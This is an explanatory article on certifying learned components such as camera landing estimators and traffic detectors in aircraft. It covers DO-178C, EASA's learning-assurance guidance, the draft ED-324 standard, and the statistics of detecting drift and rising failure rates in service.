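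The main standard is DO-178C, published in 2011, which American and European regulators accept. It lists objectives for each software level, such as confirming that every requirement has a test.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
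| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the program |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage of the code required |

A fifth level, E, covers software whose failure has no effect on safety. The standard says that a level does not imply a failure rate, so an engineer can't use level B in a calculation to mean one failure in ten million hours. Software developed under the standard has a good service record, although nobody knows how much of that is due to the process.

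### Why learned components don't fit

The process depends on tracing each requirement to particular lines of code and to the tests that check them. A landing network may have a million parameters, and no group of them corresponds to a requirement such as "find the runway in rain".

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that measures of test coverage also lose their value for neural networks. If a conventional program has separate code for wet runways and all its tests use dry ones, a coverage tool will show that some code never ran. But a neural network sends every image through all its neurons, so a single test case can produce 100 percent coverage.

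A more basic difficulty is that a learned estimator makes errors even when its developers follow the process perfectly. Engineers can correct a faulty line of code, but they cannot remove every error from a camera network. Someone therefore has to decide how many errors are acceptable and then measure them, which the process for conventional software was designed to avoid.

### What EASA asks for

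EASA requires *learning assurance*. Developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs as required on new data and under disturbances.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For the landing camera, the steps would be roughly these:

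1. State the operating domain and the required accuracy.
2. Derive requirements for the data, such as the share of approaches at dusk and the accuracy of the reference positions.
3. Collect the data and check them against those requirements.
4. Train the network and verify it on independent test data.
5. Convert it for the onboard computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. Install it and test the complete system against the original requirements.

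Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's main objectives, which require applicants to define performance measures, check the network against them on independent data that reflect service conditions, and provide quantified generalization bounds. The last objective is ambitious because the MLEAP project's results on such bounds were inconclusive for deep networks. EASA leaves applicants to propose suitable measures, whereas the FDA's glucose rules set the pass marks.

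EASA will at first accept learned components only if they are trained offline on labeled examples and are not at level A or B. This excludes the landing estimator if a wrong position counts as a hazardous failure, because hazardous failures require level B.

EASA's concept papers are not binding. EASA describes the second issue as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. It can apply these objectives to a particular project through a formal review document. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June and took comments until August 12. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and advanced automation that may operate with no person present.

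Binding rules are further off. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had still not responded to them. A planned second proposal would adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. Until binding rules are in place, EASA approves learned systems case by case.

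### A joint standard, still in draft

Industry and regulators have been working since 2019 on ED-324/ARP6983, a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. A 2025 presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31. Worked examples are due in June 2027.

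The first edition covers only up to level C. SAE International and EUROCAE describe this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B.

The presentation also shows how hard it is to fit learned components into the old categories for qualifying software. One statement treats a deployed model like any other software, either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Another equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and accepted errors. The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means "wrong no more often than the requirement allows", which must be checked statistically.

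The FAA has objected that the draft focuses more on the development process than on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements, and supply evidence that they are met, for the deployed model's expected error, confidence in that figure and the model's sensitivity to small input changes. The objection is sound, because a team can document every step of its data collection and still deliver a network that fails too often. But statistical evidence alone can't support the strictest targets, so the FAA's approach doesn't make level A achievable either.

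### The first learned systems in the cockpit

The FAA has been learning from individual projects. In one, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy its rules. The function is at level D because it only makes recommendations to the pilot. It should also be unusually easy to test, because the original algorithm can supply the right answer for any input, and only computing time limits how much ground truth the developers can create.

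A runway overrun alert, which repeatedly predicts during the approach whether the aircraft can stop before the end of the runway, may be the first system with a learned component to be approved in Europe. Brazil's aviation regulator, Anac (2025), issued a special condition for artificial intelligence, including neural networks, in connection with Embraer's system. EASA has since approved that system for the E2 airliner, according to AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026). The article mentions only "predictive algorithms", so it's unclear how much of the system is learned.

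PilotEye, a traffic detector from Daedalean and the American company Avidyne, is closer to the landing camera. It uses a camera and neural networks to find other aircraft, including gliders that transmit no position. Its approval has slipped repeatedly:

- In May 2023, Avidyne was aiming for FAA certification that year, as reported by Hughes (2023), in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first*.
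- AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* later gave the end of 2025, with two of four audits complete.
- EASA's AI program manager then spoke of a possible certification of an AI traffic detector early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

The defense company Destinus bought Daedalean in January 2026. Its announcement (Destinus, 2026) calls Daedalean's technology certified but names no certificate. As of October 2026, no approval of PilotEye appears to have been publicly announced.

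PilotEye is to meet level C. For conventional software, this means written requirements, tests traced to them, and tests that run every statement in the code. For the learned part, the data and performance evidence described above replaces most of the code checks. The corresponding limit for the whole system is about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. Showing even that by testing alone would take 300,000 flight hours without a failure.

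A pilot aid is the first step toward approval because the aircraft doesn't depend on it. According to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, the PilotEye detector backs up existing traffic-avoidance systems, and its network doesn't change during operation. The pilot may still see a glider that the detector misses.

This argument fails if pilots stop looking. Suppose a pilot alone misses 20 percent of dangerous gliders and the detector misses 30 percent. If their misses are independent, both fail in 6 percent of cases. But if pilots come to trust the detector and miss 70 percent themselves, both fail in 21 percent, slightly more than the 20 percent missed without the detector. EASA (2026) warns more generally, in a paper for aviation authorities, that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

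### Road vehicles

For cars, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 also leave the target failure rate to the manufacturer instead of setting one for every perception system. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a wet road. It requires the manufacturer to define an acceptable risk and derive validation targets from it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of safety argument to AI components and their data.

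The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems gives one death in ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market, though manufacturers may justify another measure. Showing that a system meets this criterion by the 3/n rule would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion kilometers at an average of 50 km/h. A new model can't have such a record before it goes on sale, so the manufacturer has to rely on other arguments first and accumulate the distance in service.

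### Recording what happened

To learn from an estimator's use in service, an operator has to know when it was wrong. For each approach, the landing system could store its estimates and stated uncertainties, the monitor's decisions, the positions from other instruments and the software version. Images take more space. At one million grayscale pixels per frame, one approach produces 1.8 gigabytes before compression, so 100,000 approaches a year produce 180 terabytes.

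An operator might therefore keep images only when something looks wrong, for example when the camera and the satellite receiver disagree. But this misses failures that don't trigger a recording. A random sample of ordinary approaches can reveal them, although a 1 percent sample will contain only about one in 100 of these failures.

Ground truth is easier to obtain after the flight, because analysts can use measurements from both before and after the moment in question. If the earlier and later data give independent position estimates, each with a standard deviation of 2.4 meters, combining them reduces the standard deviation to 1.7 meters. Corrections from ground stations can improve the result further. The resulting reference still has faults, so some discrepancies between it and the estimator will not be estimator errors.

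The share of failures that the operator discovers also has to stay constant. If crews report half the share of failures they used to once the system becomes familiar, the real failure rate can double while the reported rate stays the same.

### Input drift and failures

Comparing service images with test images requires no ground truth, so it can begin on the first day. *Drift* is a distribution shift that develops over time. A standard way to look for a change in the inputs is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For a measure such as brightness, the analyst plots the share of approaches below each value, once for the test data and once for service, and finds the largest vertical gap between the two curves. With *n* independent approaches in each set, a gap is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds about

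1.36 × √(2/n).

With 1,000 approaches in each set, the threshold is 6.1 percentage points. Suppose fog at night produces the darkest images and rises from 2 percent of approaches in the test set to 10 percent in service. The gap is about 8 points, so the statistical test will probably detect the change.

Developers who run many such tests need a stricter limit, because checking 20 measures every week at the 5 percent level would cause about one false alarm a week. Tests on large samples can also flag differences too small to matter. With a million approaches in each set, a gap of 0.2 points is significant, although it may not affect the estimator.

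An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong. A new camera setting could make every image brighter without changing the errors. Failures can also increase without visible drift. A wet road that appears in one approach out of 5,000 moves any of these curves by at most 0.02 percentage points. The runway database may also list a width of 45 meters for a runway that is 60 meters wide. The images would look ordinary, but a calculation that relies on the width would place the aircraft a quarter closer to the runway than it is.

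Disagreement with an independent instrument is a better warning than brightness because it responds to the error itself. But it misses errors that both instruments share.

In its paper, EASA says authorities should ask applicants how they will detect problems such as drift, declining performance and unexpected behavior after deployment. The paper sets no threshold at which an operator must act.

### How long it takes to notice a higher failure rate

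Suppose an approved system should fail at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and the operator wants to know whether the real rate is twice as high. The operator accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the rate is as promised, and wants an 80 percent chance of an alarm if it has doubled. Let λ₀ be the promised rate and λ₁ the higher one. If failures are independent and their number is roughly Gaussian, the required number of hours is

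T = (1.645√λ₀ + 0.842√λ₁)² / (λ₁ − λ₀)².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the values that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probabilities of 5 and 20 percent, respectively. For rates of 1 and 2 failures per 100,000 hours, the formula gives about 800,000 hours. In that time, the operator would expect 8 failures at the promised rate and 16 at the higher one.

A hundred airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would need 2.7 years to accumulate about 800,000 flight hours, while a thousand small aircraft flying 100 hours a year each would need eight. If the developers release a new network in the meantime, the earlier hours may no longer count in full.

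The Gaussian approximation is slightly optimistic for such small counts. The table uses exact probabilities instead.

| Real failure rate | Hours needed | Number of failures that triggers the alarm | Expected failures in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100,000 | 906,000 | 15 | 18 |
| 5 in 100,000 | 110,000 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 2 | 3 |

Monitoring can therefore expose a serious mistake fairly quickly but takes years to expose a moderate one. The operator can save time by checking after every failure instead of waiting for a fixed date. Abraham Wald's sequential test compares the probability of the record so far at each of the two rates and stops when their ratio is large or small enough. If the rate has doubled, the test takes roughly 500,000 hours on average, or about ten failures.

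Detecting a rise in the landing camera's failure rate from one to two per ten million approaches would take about 80 million approaches, or 800 years for a fleet making 100,000 a year.

### Should the public take part in the test?

*Staged deployment* means introducing a system gradually. The landing estimator might first run in the background while other instruments guide the aircraft. It could then advise the crew, later steer in clear weather, and finally steer in fog.

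Supporters can point out that no test program reproduces real conditions. The 1,000 test approaches will probably miss a wet road that appears once in 5,000 approaches, but a fleet making 100,000 approaches a year will encounter it about 20 times. While the system runs in the background, the resulting errors harm nobody. If the system prevents accidents, every year of delay also leads to deaths.

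Expanding use gradually can also limit the risk. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor might be 90 percent sure that the system never fails and assume the worst about the remaining 10 percent. If each new stage is as long as all earlier failure-free use combined, the chance of any failure in that stage is then at most 2.6 percent. If each stage adds only 10 percent to the earlier use, the limit is about 0.4 percent.

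Opponents can reply that this calculation assumes most of what the developers need to show, since it is hard to justify being 90 percent sure that a camera network is perfect. Without that assumption, the 1,000 test approaches without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 percent, or about 30 failures in the next 10,000 approaches. Passengers have not agreed to that risk and can't assess it. Crews catch some failures, but a crew that has watched the system succeed a thousand times may be slow to intervene. A company that has paid for a fleet also has reasons to move to the next stage early. A clean record in clear weather is also weak evidence that the system is safe in fog.

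The objections are weak while the estimator runs in the background and much stronger once its output is used for control. The case for proceeding then depends on an independent backup whose performance the developers have measured. The developers should also write down in advance how large each stage will be and how many failures will end it, because they will be tempted to explain failures away afterward.

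### Near misses as an earlier warning

Operators can detect problems sooner by counting near misses instead of waiting for failures. For the landing camera, a near miss might be an error between 3 and 5 meters. If there are 100 near misses for every failure, they can detect a doubling of both rates after about 8,000 hours instead of 800,000. In 8,000 hours at the doubled rates, the operator would expect 16 near misses but only 0.16 failures.

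This works only if the ratio between near misses and failures stays the same. Estimating that ratio also requires observing failures, and with 16 of them the estimate is uncertain by about 25 percent. Updating the network can also change the ratio. Suppose haze causes 1,000 near misses and 10 failures per million hours. A new network halves both figures but mistakes certain roads for runways, which adds 20 failures and no near misses because the error jumps straight past 5 meters. Near misses fall from 1,000 to 500, while failures rise from 10 to 25.
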